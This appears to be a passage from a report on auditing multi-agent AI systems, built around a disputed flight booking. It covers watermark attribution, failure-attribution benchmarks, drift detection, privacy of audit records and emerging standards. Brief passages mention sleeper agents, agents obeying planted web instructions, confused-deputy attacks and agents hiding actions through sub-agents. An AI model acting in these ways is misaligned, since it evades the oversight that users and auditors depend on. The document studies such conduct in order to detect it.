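Sometimes an auditor has only the text that the agents produced, for example because somebody pasted it into an email. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, describe a way to identify which agent wrote each part. It works like a watermark:

1. Each agent has its own secret key. As the agent writes, its software uses the key to make some tokens (words or parts of words) slightly more likely and others slightly less likely.
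2. An auditor who holds a registry of the keys scores the text against each one.
3. Where the best-matching key changes, the auditor infers that a different agent began writing.

A single token is weak evidence, so the auditor averages over a window of *w* tokens:

*f*(*t*, *a*) = (*x*ₜ(*a*) + … + *x*ₜ₊𝓌₋₁(*a*)) / *w*

Here *x*ⱼ(*a*) measures how well token *j* fits agent *a*'s key, and *t* is the start of the window.

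In tests with four to six agents, the new watermarking method attributed tokens to the right agent with an accuracy of 0.818 to 0.867. Two existing watermarking methods, adapted to the same task, scored 0.744 to 0.842. Without a watermark, a statistical method that compared the text with a profile of each agent scored 0.729 to 0.766, and language models that guessed the authors from the text alone scored below 0.33. The new watermark was therefore only about 5 to 12 percentage points more accurate than the statistical method.

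A separate test measured how often three standard methods could identify the agent that caused a failure from the transcript of the run. They were right in about 35% to 54% of cases when the transcripts included the agents' names, but in only 0% to 4% when the names were removed. Using the watermark to restore the names raised accuracy to between 21.5% and 24.5%. An auditor who relied on this approach would still blame the wrong agent about three times in four.

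The method also requires the agents' operators to cooperate in advance. Heavy rewriting gradually erases the signal, and Nian, Cao and colleagues did not test whether someone could deliberately remove or forge it. In the flight example, a message as short as "best seat to Lisbon, at most 2,000 euros" would probably contain too few tokens for the method to work. Even a perfect result would show only who wrote the message, not whether the traveller had authorised the amount.

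### Finding the agent and step that caused a failure

An auditor with complete logs still has to find the mistake. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark for this task. Experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each of its 184 failed runs. The best methods at the time identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%, according to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026).

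Scores have since risen. In *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a small model to select the 20% of steps that look least like a normal run, then pass these steps and their immediate neighbours to a language model. Their best combination identifies the right agent in 72.3% of cases and the right step in 50.0%. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a newer method that finds the right step more often than the methods it was compared with.

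Stronger general-purpose models still often fail to find the step where a run went wrong. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic on Who&When transcripts. The models found the right step in 43% to 52% of the short runs and 25% to 39% of the long ones. The percentages imply that the long set had only 28 runs, so a single run changes a model's score by 3.6 percentage points, and small differences between models on that set mean little.

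Failures are easier to trace when the records include the input each agent received. Who&When's logs contain what each agent wrote but not its input. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that, without these inputs, developers could not reliably find the cause in at least 21% of Who&When's cases. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failures with full inputs, outputs and system settings. One method found the right step in 30% of these cases with the full record and 17% with the outputs alone. Letting it rerun parts of the task raised the average from 30.3% to 33.3%. For the flight, this supports recording each request as the agent received it, as well as the message the agent sent on.

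Long runs are harder to audit. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 human-labelled failures, averaging 156 steps each. In one, an agent planning a trip read a nightly hotel price as the total for two nights. Later checks corrected a different mistake in the budget but not the hotel price. An auditor reading backwards from the final plan would find several agents repeating the wrong figure before reaching the agent that introduced it.

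The table gives the strongest overall results from the papers behind these figures. The papers used different models and definitions, so the rows differ in more than difficulty.

| Benchmark | Failed runs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | 184 | 72.3% | 50.0% |
| TraceElephant | 220 | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| LongRCA Bench | 1,140 | 51.1% | 24.1% |

Always guessing the role most often at fault in each type of task would score 40.3%, so the 51.1% is less impressive than it looks. Who&When Pro, by contrast, has 12,326 short runs with deliberately inserted errors. Methods already find nearly all the errors in its single-agent runs, so *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves those runs out.

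### Why experts disagree about the cause

People also find this task difficult. When two annotators labelled the same run for *LongRCA Bench*, they chose the same step only 40.3% of the time. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In et al., 2026), three experts independently marked every step they considered faulty in 289 runs. Of the steps that anyone marked, 16.2% were marked by all three experts and 56.1% by only one. The paper concludes that many failures have several reasonable explanations and that low scores reflect benchmarks that accept only one. That probably explains part of the low scores, but the best method on LongRCA Bench still falls well short of the agreement between two people.

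Some of the disagreement is about responsibility, not facts. Suppose the agency's agent wrongly raised the traveller's limit, and the airline's agent was supposed to check the limit but didn't. LongRCA Bench attributes the failure to the earliest serious error that nobody repaired, so the agency would be at fault. TraceElephant attributes it to the point at which failure became inevitable, which can be a missed check by an agent whose job was to catch the error. Under that rule, the airline would be at fault. Methods trained on the two benchmarks would therefore apply different liability rules, and the companies should choose a rule in their contracts before using either method.

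These benchmarks may underestimate what an auditor could do with good delegation records, because they mostly test whether a model can infer a mistake from a transcript. The flight records also contain the limits that each agent received and passed on, so ordinary software can find the step where 280 became 2,000. How much such records would help in general is unknown. Wang and colleagues found no benchmark in their catalogue that evaluates the complete provenance chain.

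Rerunning the task with one thing changed is a more direct test of what caused an error. *CARE* (2026), a system for improving customer-service agents, does this separately for the model, its instructions and its tools, where feasible. Suppose the agency reruns the booking 100 times and gets business class 40 times. With a corrected prompt that falls to 2, and with a different model it falls to 5. Either change would have prevented most of the errors, so it would be misleading to blame only the prompt or only the model. *CARE* labels cases "multi-cause or unknown" when it can't isolate the cause. An outside auditor would need the agency's help to run such a test, since only the agency has the prompt and the software.

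### Comparing access with authority

An auditor can also look for problems before anyone complains. Drift detection compares what an agent touched with what its principal allowed. If *G*(*d*) is the set of actions and resources that delegation *d* permits, and *T*(*d*) is the set that the agent actually used, the drift is

*T*(*d*) \ *G*(*d*)

or everything in *T*(*d*) that is not in *G*(*d*). Suppose the traveller's agent may read fares, read the traveller's passport details and create one booking. Its records show all three, plus a search of the traveller's work email. The email search is the drift.

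The auditor can get *T*(*d*) by running Mishra and Sharad's standard query for one delegation number, after adding any verbs it leaves out, such as "search". The results include each resource's type and sensitivity. The auditor should also include grants derived from the original grant, or an agent could hide the email search by giving it to a sub-agent.

The comparison is only as precise as the grant. If the traveller wrote "manage my travel", that might permit the email search, and the auditor would have no clear boundary to check. Coarse records cause a similar problem. If both sets described every ticket purchase only as a "write", the comparison would show no drift.

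When an agent has been granted broad access, the auditor can compare its actions with its past behaviour instead. Mishra and Sharad give the example of a "sleeper" agent that behaves well in many runs and later opens sensitive files. If an agent has booked 1,000 trips without opening the traveller's work email, its first search of that email is worth checking, although it may only have been looking for a booking confirmation.

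Drift detection also depends on how soon the records arrive. If the agency sends its records to the audit store at midnight, the auditor can't detect a bad purchase from 14:05 until almost ten hours later. Nian and colleagues call this delay audit detection latency. A delayed check is too late to stop that purchase, as a live check could have, but it might still catch the next one.

### Intent and joint causes

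Even a complete set of records may not explain why an agent exceeded its authority. The agency's agent might have misread the request, obeyed instructions planted in a web page, or followed a company policy of selling expensive seats. Mishra and Sharad say their records link actions to a delegation but don't show whether a deviation was intentional, accidental or the result of manipulation.

An auditor who has the prompts can sometimes learn what the agency wanted. A line such as "prefer airlines that pay us commission" would be good evidence of that, though not proof that the line caused the purchase. The traveller's refund probably doesn't depend on the agency's motive, because the agency exceeded its authority in any case. A regulator deciding whether to punish the agency for fraud would care much more about it.

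Harm can also come from several actions that were all permitted. Suppose a flight has 100 economy seats left, and 60 travellers' agents each try to hold two seats while they compare prices. The airline allows free holds of this size, so the first 50 agents take every seat. Another traveller's agent, which is allowed to book any cabin, then finds no economy seats and pays for business class. Every agent followed its rules, but many of the held seats may go unused.

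Imagining the events without one agent doesn't help to identify a culprit. If any one of the 50 agents had not asked for seats, the next in the queue would have taken them, and the last traveller would still have flown business class. For joint behaviour, Nian and colleagues propose that the auditor recover a network of the components involved, with a link wherever one component's output influenced another's action. Such a network would show how the seats ran out, but not how to divide the cost of the more expensive ticket. To treat the holds as a violation, the airline would need a rule about their combined effect, such as a cap on the share of seats that agents can hold without paying.

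## Privacy costs of linkable identities and records

The six records used to settle the flight dispute also describe the traveller. They contain the traveller's request, the price limit, the names of everyone who handled the booking and the time of each step. Several companies keep copies, which staff at any of them might read long after the trip.

### What the audit fields reveal

Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that the fields that connect the records also inform every company that receives them.

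| Field | Use in an audit | What the airline could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Trace identifier | Finds every record of the booking | That the booking belongs to a larger task, and roughly how large |
| Parent identifier | Puts the records in order | The structure of that task |
| Delegation chain | Shows who acted for whom | Which assistant and which agency the traveller uses |

An agent identifier may last for years, whereas a trace identifier lasts for one task. Suppose the traveller's agent uses the same identifier with an airline, a health-advice site and a job board. Only the airline knows the traveller's name, because a ticket needs one. If the three companies compare their logs, or sell them to the same data broker, whoever holds the combined logs can connect the name to the health questions and the job search. Privacy researchers call this linkability, the ability to tell that separate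 records concern the same person.

Records of delegated tasks also reveal more than records of website visits. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, compares visiting several airline websites with giving an agent a full instruction. The visits suggest that the person is planning a trip, while the instruction might reveal that the flight has to accommodate a medical condition, cost less than a certain amount and get the person to a job interview without their employer finding out. Flanagan notes that no company involved necessarily needs all of this information. The airline may need to know about the medical condition, but no company needs to know about the interview to sell a ticket.

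The limits on an agent's authority are also sensitive. If an airline can see that an agent may spend up to 280 euros on an economy ticket, it has little reason to offer the seat for 180.

### Different identifiers for each service

The traveller's agent could give each service a different identifier, for example a keyed hash of the service's name. The airline would know the agent as `a71` and the job board would know it as `q09`, so they could not join their logs on that field. Each service would still recognise returning customers and could build its own profile of them. The services could also still link their logs by matching other details, such as an email address, a payment card or the exact time of a request.

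In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much changing identifiers prevents records from being linked. They ran three simulated workflows in which agents handled customers' data, replaced the customers' identifiers with pseudonyms, and tested whether an attacker could tell which runs involved the same customer and the same input data. A score of 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. When each customer kept one pseudonym throughout, the attack scored 1 in all three workflows. With a new pseudonym for every run, it scored 0.96, 0.88 and 0.50. New pseudonyms reduced the attack to guesswork in one workflow but barely weakened it in another, probably because other details of the runs still matched.

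Per-service identifiers make it harder for the auditor to find all the records of a booking, and Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest them only where nobody needs to correlate the records. In a dispute, the traveller could hand over the secret key so that the auditor can recompute the identifiers. But the key would also let the auditor find the traveller at the health-advice site, so handing over only the identifiers involved in the dispute would be safer.

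### Identifiers encrypted to a named auditor

The traveller's agent could instead encrypt the trace identifier with an auditor's public key. The agency and the airline would store the encrypted value without being able to read it, and the auditor could later decrypt it and join their records.

Encrypting the identifier doesn't prevent linking if every company receives the same encrypted value, because that value then works as an identifier itself. Good encryption schemes produce a different result each time, but the agency's agent can't encrypt the identifier again if it can't read it. Some schemes would let the agent change the encrypted value for each company without decrypting it, though they add complexity. The times and sizes of the messages remain visible in any case.

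Only the named auditor can use the encrypted identifier to link bookings. The agency's engineers can't use it to trace a fault, and a court that appoints a different auditor needs the first one's cooperation. The parties also have to choose the auditor before they know what the dispute will be about. Anyone who steals the auditor's private key can link every booking encrypted for that auditor.

### Opaque references at company boundaries

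When the agency contacts the airline, it could replace the delegation chain with a reference such as `ref-9041` and keep the list of names in its own audit store. The airline would still know that the agency sent the request and when, but not which assistant the traveller uses or how many agents handled the request. A ticket needs a passenger's name, so for a booking the reference mainly hides the software and companies behind the request. It would hide more in a price search, which needs no name. The agency also has to create a new reference for each task, because the airline could use a repeated one to recognise the same customer.

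This is probably the most damaging countermeasure for the auditor, because the agency controls the only link between the airline's records and the traveller's. In the flight case, the agency is also at fault. It could claim to have lost the list, or produce a false one. Registering a hash of the list on the day of the booking would prevent the agency from substituting another list later, but it could still refuse to produce the list.

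### Hashes in place of content

Registering only a hash of a conversation in a transparency log hides the text, but Kühlewind and Birkholz note that the log's readers still learn when an interaction took place.

A plain hash protects a short, predictable message badly. Nobody can run SHA-256 backwards, but anyone can hash a guess and compare the results. Suppose the agency's requests always have the form "cheapest [cabin] seat to [city], at most [limit] euros". With 3 cabins, 5,000 cities and 200 likely price limits, there are

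3 × 5,000 × 200 = 3,000,000

possible messages. A laptop that computes a million hashes per second can try them all in three seconds. Adding one of 365 travel dates raises the time to about 18 minutes. Plain hashes also reveal when two records have the same content, since the same passport number always produces the same hash.

The usual remedy is a salt, a long random value that the agency adds to the message before hashing it:

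*h* = H(salt ‖ message)

With a secret 32-byte salt, an attacker would have to guess both the salt and the message, which is not feasible. If the agency published the salt next to the hash, the attacker could include it in each guess, and the search would again take seconds. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2026), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, says in its guidelines on blockchains that hashes without a salt or key are generally not enough to protect personal data on a public chain.

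The auditor can check a salted hash only with the original message and the salt. If the agency loses either, the log proves that some record existed at 14:05 but not what was in it.

### Credentials that disclose selected attributes

Some credentials let an agent show a few attributes and withhold the rest. The traveller's agent could prove that it is allowed to buy airline tickets without revealing who made its model or what else it is allowed to buy.

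But hiding attributes does not prevent linking if the credential always shows the same identifier. In Ramil and colleagues' framework, every selection of attributes includes the agent's permanent decentralised identifier. Their example disclosure to a compliance auditor also includes the owner's identifier but withholds the agent's model and performance figures. That may be right for an auditor, but if the agent showed the same selection to an airline and a job board, it would hide its technical details and still reveal its link to the person who owns it.

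The auditor also can't see what the agent withheld from the airline, because the airline never received it and so couldn't store it. If the airline's record contains only "permission to buy: valid", the auditor can't tell from it whether the permission covered business class.

### When redaction removes the wrong things

Companies often redact their logs before sharing them, which can remove evidence and still leave the customer identifiable. Xu and colleagues gave a diagnostic program the records of 210 faulty runs, some of which had returned the wrong customer's data. With the full records, the program repaired or correctly left alone all 210 cases. After a standard tool had removed email addresses and similar patterns, it succeeded in only 140 and detected none of the 60 cases that involved another customer's data. An attacker with a list of 32 candidates could still identify the customer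 whose data was requested in 225 of 240 redacted runs, because identifiers remained in places such as encoded notifications.

Two other methods preserved all 210 successes and defeated this attacker. One used new pseudonyms for each run, and the other replaced the identifiers with a comparison, such as "none of these records belongs to the requested customer". The pseudonyms covered the same identifier formats that the attacker searched for, so they might not defeat other attackers. A separately written diagnostic program succeeded in all 42 cases with pseudonyms, 39 with comparisons and 28 after standard redaction.

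Numbers can also identify people. An attacker who knew how many rows of data each customer had could identify the right customer in 97 of the 240 runs, whichever of 15 methods had processed the records. Removing seven counters from the comparison version stopped this attack and did not reduce the number of repairs the original program made.

For the flight, a comparison might read "the agency authorised a different cabin from the one requested". That would be enough to decide the refund without showing the auditor the medical condition or the interview. However, someone has to compute the comparison honestly, and the agency would have a reason not to.

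### Proof of authority without identity

Flanagan points out that a service can establish that an agent has authority without knowing who granted it. An airline that is paid in advance mostly needs to know that the payment is good and that the agent is allowed to buy the ticket.

Zero-knowledge proofs go further by letting someone verify that a statement is true without learning anything else. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) applies them to an agent's permissions and describes a prototype. The airline would see a public statement, such as "this agent may buy this economy ticket for 240 euros", and a proof that a valid grant supports it. The traveller's signed grant, including the 300-euro limit, would stay private. The airline would still learn that the limit is at least 240 euros, and it could learn more by raising the price until the agent stopped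 producing proofs.

Related credentials can hide the whole delegation chain from the airline. According to *PCC* (2026), existing versions still reveal the chain's length and structure to whoever prepares the proof. That could be an outside company, since these proofs take a lot of computation.

The main reply is that someone has to be liable when an agent causes harm. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) argues that even complete monitoring of an anonymous agent can leave nobody to sue. Flanagan also considers liability perhaps the most compelling reason to identify agents. If the traveller's agent paid with a stolen card, proof of its authority would not help the airline find the culprit.

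These positions are compatible, because a person can be traceable without being visible to every service. Chocron and colleagues propose one way to trace the person when a vendor hosts the agent's model. An authorised party plants distinctive signals in content that the agent reads, then asks the vendor to search a short period of its logs for them. The vendor can then find the account, even if the agent never carried a public identifier. The signals must be planted while the agent is still active, so the method suits a continuing scam better than a disputed ticket.

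The flight dispute needs even less. The traveller made the complaint and can come forward voluntarily, and the agency and the airline are companies whose names are already public. A sensible default would identify companies openly and keep private individuals' identities sealed unless their agents cause harm.

### Who may open the records

He and colleagues describe a Chinese national system that they helped design on this principle. It was due to launch in the third quarter of 2026. An airline that checks an agent's credential learns that a verified person or organisation stands behind the agent, but not which one. For individuals, the identifying records are split between two government bodies. The State Information Center can link the agent to a reference number, and the Ministry of Public Security can link that number to a person. To identify someone, a legal authority has to obtain the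 number from the first body and take it to the second.

This protects the traveller well against companies and against a leak at either body, but much less against the state, which can compel both. He and colleagues acknowledge that only law and policy guard against an improper request, that the system doesn't notify the person, and that no overseer can currently combine the two bodies' logs to check for abuse. The agent's public address is also the same everywhere, so services can still pool their records and may recognise the owner from what the agent does. The State Information Center can link all of one person's agents to each other.

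This privacy also makes it harder for an agent's victims to find out who is responsible, because they have to start a legal process first. Many would probably give up rather than do that over a stolen 1,840 euros. The trace may also end at someone who was paid to register the agent.

*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) warns that logging for accountability can become surveillance, and suggests dividing audit trails into layers with different access rules. For the flight, the airline's support staff might see the ticket and its price, an auditor might also see the grants, and nobody would read the traveller's original words unless the dispute depended on them. Travellers could also see who had opened their records, as Swiss patients can with their medical documents.

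### Retention and deletion

Kühlewind and Birkholz leave guidance on retention to a later specification. A single retention period would be a poor choice because the parts of a record differ in usefulness and sensitivity. The agency could delete the full conversation soon after the trip and keep the price, the cabin and the grants until the deadline for refund claims. The law sets some periods. The EDPB cites EU anti-money-laundering rules, which require the firms they cover to keep identification and transaction data for at least five years after a business relationship ends.

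European law also gives people a right to have personal data erased in many circumstances, which fits badly with a log that nobody can edit. The EDPB does not accept technical impossibility as an excuse, and says that a blockchain's lifetime is not automatically a suitable retention period. Its guidelines concern blockchains, but an append-only transparency log raises the same problem. A salted hash allows a partial solution:

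1. The agency puts only the salted hash in the log, and keeps the record and the salt in its own database.
2. While disputes are possible, an auditor can obtain both and check them against the log.
3. When the retention period ends, the agency deletes the record and the salt. The hash stays, so proofs about other entries still work, but it should no longer lead anyone to the traveller.

The third step works only if the airline, the auditor and everyone else with a copy delete theirs too. It also doesn't remove other identifying data from the log. If the traveller's agent signed each entry with the same long-lived key, the entries would still be linkable after the agency deleted every salt. The EDPB therefore applies retention periods to public keys and to the transactions signed with them.

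The EDPB treats the hash as personal data, and advises against putting even hashed data on a blockchain where erasure would be difficult. *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain*, a commentary by the law firm Slaughter and May, criticizes the guidelines for not explaining when hashing or encryption would make data effectively anonymous. A company that relies on deleting salts therefore still takes some legal risk.

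Companies can also use deletion to destroy evidence. The agency might erase the message containing "at most 280 euros" and call this good privacy practice. EU law allows companies to refuse an erasure request when they need the data for a legal claim, but that exception doesn't oblige the agency to keep a message that would harm its case. The companies should therefore agree on a minimum retention period as well as a maximum, and the traveller's agent should keep a signed copy of what it sent.

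## Standards bodies and government programmes

The three companies in the flight case could agree in a contract on the format of their records and how long to keep them, but an agent that books with hundreds of airlines needs standards that those airlines have already adopted. At least half a dozen organisations are working on standards for agents. Most of this work deals with an agent's identity and access rights, and little of it with how to describe what the agent did.

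### Two proposals at the IETF

The IETF is further along with identity and permissions than with auditing. OAuth token exchange is a published standard, and the WIMSE group is working on identities for agents. In May 2026, Kühlewind requested a birds-of-a-feather session (BoF), a meeting where engineers discuss whether the IETF should start a new working group. The proposed group, AUDIT, would define a common model for audit records and a way to pass audit context between services. The IETF declined the request on 6 July without recording a reason. Overlap may have counted against it, since the request lists six IETF groups that work on related technology.

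The session took place in November at the IETF's meeting in San Francisco, where identifying agents was a recurring theme, according to Flanagan. The agenda ruled out presentations of technical solutions and set aside half an hour for open discussion of AUDIT's scope and charter. The IETF's leadership must approve a charter before a BoF can lead to a working group. The working group would then have to write and agree on the record format, so a finished standard is probably years away.

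A separate BoF in Vienna on 23 July considered a wider proposal, Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto). Its proponents, from companies including Nokia, Huawei and Cisco, want to add a layer between internet connections and the protocols that run over them, such as A2A and MCP. In one of their examples, about a business trip, the user says "cancel the hotel, keep the flight", and the cancellation has to reach the right agents at several companies without disturbing the others.

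A co-chair compiled the IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) with the help of an AI agent, and they are still a draft. They include these results from shows of hands:

| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the problem well understood, solvable and useful? | 124 | 72 | 14 |
| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 | 8 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
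| Are the initial deliverables correct? | 92 | 58 | 49 |
| Should the IETF form a group with this charter? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Would you write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Would you implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

The results are not binding, since the IETF confirms consensus on its mailing lists. They also look contradictory, because participants supported a group "with this charter" by three to one but rejected the charter's scope by about the same margin. Some people may have wanted a group first and a better charter later. One proponent warned against confusing "is it correct" with "is it complete", so some of the 124 may have wanted a larger scope. Others clearly wanted a smaller one, and several speakers suggested dropping or postponing parts of the plan.

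The drop from 137 people willing to work on drafts to 42 willing to implement the result is a worse sign for adoption. But the chairs added the implementation question during the session, and only 110 people answered it.

After the session, the chairs were to revise the charter on a new mailing list. In November, the AUDIT agenda still listed agentproto as related work, so the two efforts had not merged.

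Agentproto would leave identity and authorisation to WIMSE and OAuth, and its draft charter excluded the security of agents' behaviour. One participant objected that the protocol should at least provide signals that an audit could use. Another pointed out that sessions end and credentials expire, so an auditor needs a lasting record of who was responsible for an agent. This participant asked whether agentproto would treat this as a gap or assume that another group was handling it, but the minutes include no reply.

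### NIST's project and its ten tenets

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is mostly not writing new protocols for agents. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) builds example systems from commercial products and existing standards, then publishes a guide to what it built. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, proposed such a project in February. It would explore five areas:

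- identifying agents and distinguishing them from people
- controlling what they may access
- linking them to the users who delegated to them
- logging their actions
- tracking the prompts and data that influenced them

The paper's list of standards includes little on logging and data tracking, which are central to auditing. It names MCP, OAuth, OpenID Connect (a sign-in standard built on OAuth) and SPIFFE, along with a standard for creating and deleting accounts and another for writing access rules. None of these is a vocabulary for recording actions. The paper asks reviewers how agents could log "their actions and intent" in a tamper-proof way, but not what terms the logs should use.

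The initial project also covers only agents inside a company, where it is easier to control both the agents and the systems they use. Its suggested examples are office work, security analysis and software development. It leaves out external agents from untrusted sources. An airline would have to treat an unknown agency's agent as one of these, so the flight case would mostly fall outside this first stage.

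Galluzzo (2026), who leads NIST's digital identity work, reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses, and later put the number at about 650, most with dozens of pages of attachments. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that the NCCoE then decided to cover consumer uses as well. This brings the project closer to the flight case.

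Most respondents wanted to adapt existing standards, while a minority wanted to replace them. Some evidence supports the minority view. Biometric Update reports that the Kantara Initiative originally planned to extend its list of digital identity risks to cover AI agents, but found the risks different enough to need a separate framework. Galluzzo also said that standards are normally "in a much more mature place" when the NCCoE begins this kind of project.

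According to NIST's August blog post *Back to the Future*, companies can already use SPIFFE to identify their agents and OAuth to give them limited access. Consumers' agents are harder to manage, because a business such as an airline has no control over them and they may use their owners' passwords. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops alternatives to passwords, is looking at credentials that would tie an agent to its user, but NIST describes this work as in its early phases.

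*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), published on 27 October, sets out ten principles, which Biometric Update summarises in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Each agent should have its own identity, separate from those of the people and systems it works for, and be traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, with a person involved when the stakes are high. The system should keep what an agent is allowed to do separate from what it decides to try, and record the agent's actions in a log that the agent can't alter.

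NIST intends the tenets to be used together. Its example is a "confused deputy" attack, in which someone tricks a program into misusing authority it legitimately holds. Checking the agent's identity would not stop such an attack, so the system also needs limited delegation and access decisions that don't depend on the agent's model.

NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet. It plans to work on the gaps through demonstrations and a practice guide. The tenets are a useful checklist for a company buying an agent system, but they don't specify a format for exchanging records between companies.

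Newer NIST pages use "super intelligence" (SI) where older ones used "AI", because a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to use the term. It also covers systems that don't surpass humans. The NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, counts producing text and graphics among basic SI capabilities. The February paper keeps "AI" in its title, so searches for NIST's work on agents need both terms.

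### The World Bank and the ITU

Some governments already let agents handle official business. Abu Dhabi has a service that renews disability cards and trade licences before they expire, and people in Ukraine can request income certificates through a chat interface. A government office dealing with such agents has to establish much the same things as an airline does.

At a webinar on 11 November, the World Bank's Marie Eichholtzer rated how well existing national systems can do this. Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* reports the ratings:

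| What the service has to establish | Existing systems |
|---|---|
| Who approved the action | Strong |
| On whose behalf the agent is acting | Partial |
| Whether someone may represent a company | Weak |
| Whether this particular action is within the agent's authority | "To be built" |

These ratings are a specialist's broad judgments, and individual countries will differ. Finland, for example, has a service that lets others check in real time whether someone may act for another person or organisation. But the order of the ratings fits the flight case well, since it is fairly easy to prove that the traveller approved something and much harder to prove that the approval covered a business-class seat at 1,840 euros.

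Eichholtzer proposes that each grant should state the principal, the grantor (the person who gave the authority), the actor, the permitted acts and their limits, whether several people must act jointly, whether the grant is still valid, and whether the actor may pass it on. The grantor and the principal can differ. If a company's travel manager authorises an agent to book for the company, the manager is the grantor and the company is the principal. If the record named only one of them, an auditor would have to guess whether the manager had the right to make the grant.

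The World Bank is working on these questions with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications. In July, the ITU launched a Focus Group on Trust and Identity for Humans and Agentic AI, with the support of 54 governments. The group scheduled its first in-person meeting for 30 November and 1 December in Paris, and two more for January and May 2027. Anyone with a free ITU account can take part.

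The focus group collects examples and writes reports and specifications, which it passes to ITU Study Group 17 or other bodies. It can't issue standards itself. Study Group 17 is responsible for X.509, the certificate format that secure websites use, so it has experience with global identity standards. It now has 25 work items on AI agents, up from eight a year earlier. A work item may be little more than a title and an editor, so the number shows interest more than progress.

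### Industry and community groups

The OpenID Foundation maintains OpenID Connect, which is part of the existing infrastructure for digital identity. Its community group on AI and identity published a paper in October 2025 on the main problems that agents create for digital identity. *OIDF responds to NIST on AI agent security* (OpenID Foundation, 2026) describes a follow-up that the group sent to NIST in March in answer to a separate request for information. In that response, the foundation warns that people expect fine-grained results from identity infrastructure that is "still maturing in its use and deployment" (OpenID Foundation, 2026).

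The Coalition for Secure AI, another industry group, released *Agentic Identity and Access Management* in March 2026. The paper offers principles and design guidance, so it is closer to NIST's tenets than to a protocol.

The Linux Foundation, which hosts A2A and MCP, introduced a standard called TRACE in August. Poireault (2026), in *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence*, describes it as providing hardware-attested evidence of what an agent ran and whether it complied with requirements. Despite its name, TRACE is closer to the attestation that Kühlewind and Birkholz include as an option than to a trace.

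At the W3C, volunteers discuss agents in several community groups, which can publish reports but not official W3C standards. W3C's *[MINUTES] CCG Atlantic 2026-04-07* (2026) covers a meeting where one of these groups saw a demonstration of MCPI, a proposal to add identity, delegation and accountability to MCP. The group also banned bots from its mailing list at that meeting. Other W3C volunteers are working on the draft ontology for agents that Di Maio reviewed.

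### Identity is ahead of vocabulary

Identity and authorisation are clearly further along than shared action vocabularies, although the lead shrinks once agents from different companies are involved.

| What an audit needs | Most advanced option | State |
|---|---|---|
| Identify a company's own agents | SPIFFE | In production |
| Pass a user's authority to an agent | OAuth token exchange | Published standard |
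| Carry an agent's identity between companies | WIMSE | Drafts in a working group |
| Tie a consumer's agent to its user | FIDO's work on agents | Early |
| Join records from several companies | AUDIT | Proposal |
| Name an agent's actions | OpenTelemetry's AI conventions | In development |

People who handle incidents have noticed the lack of common terms. NIST held a workshop in May for more than 400 participants, whose recommendations included common formats for documenting incidents and consistent terms for classifying them. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants also discussed how to trace work across several agents.

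The IETF has not settled on a definition of "AI agent". At the July session, several people asked for one before the group went further. One supporter of the work answered that a draft would clarify the term, while another said the group would not define it because drafts already existed. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, is working on its own taxonomy, and one participant hoped the IETF would adopt it.

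The gap exists partly because identity standards had a long head start. Every company with a website needs logins and certificates, so engineers could adapt existing tools for agents. A definition of "non-cancellable" is useful only to companies that sell tickets and similar goods, which must negotiate it themselves. Neither the AUDIT draft nor NIST's concept paper includes terms for cabins or cancellation.

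Some authorisation standards also look more complete than they are. OAuth's original scopes are short labels such as "book-flight". An extension that NIST recommends, Rich Authorization Requests, lets an agent ask for something more precise:

```
{ "type": "flight-booking",
  "cabin": "economy",
  "max_price": "280",
  "currency": "EUR" }
```

The OAuth extension standardises the container for permissions, but each service chooses the types and most of the fields inside it. One airline could use `max_price` for the fare alone, while another could include taxes and baggage. An agent could pass on the traveller's limit in a valid OAuth request, and the traveller could still pay more than intended. Work on permissions will therefore eventually need the same definitions as work on audit records.

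There is a case for starting on the vocabulary sooner, because an agency can't add a missing field for cancellation terms to last year's bookings. If its credentials are weak, it can replace them next year and be safer from then on.

### Overlaps and conflicts

Several groups want an identifier that links all the steps of one task. AUDIT has its trace identifier, and A2A already has a "context id" that agents share when they work towards the same goal. Agentproto would create and manage its own context. AAuth, a proposal that came up in July, uses a "mission" that covers all the interactions serving one goal. If the traveller's agent used a context id and the agency used a trace identifier, an auditor would need a record of which context id matched which trace identifier.

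One participant suggested that the IETF define what a context id means, so that A2A and other protocols could use the definition. The work would be small and probably more useful to auditors than another complete framework. Another participant wanted to keep a token that means "related to mission X" separate from one that authorises an action. Mishra and Sharad's second invariant, which separates delegations from traces, supports this.

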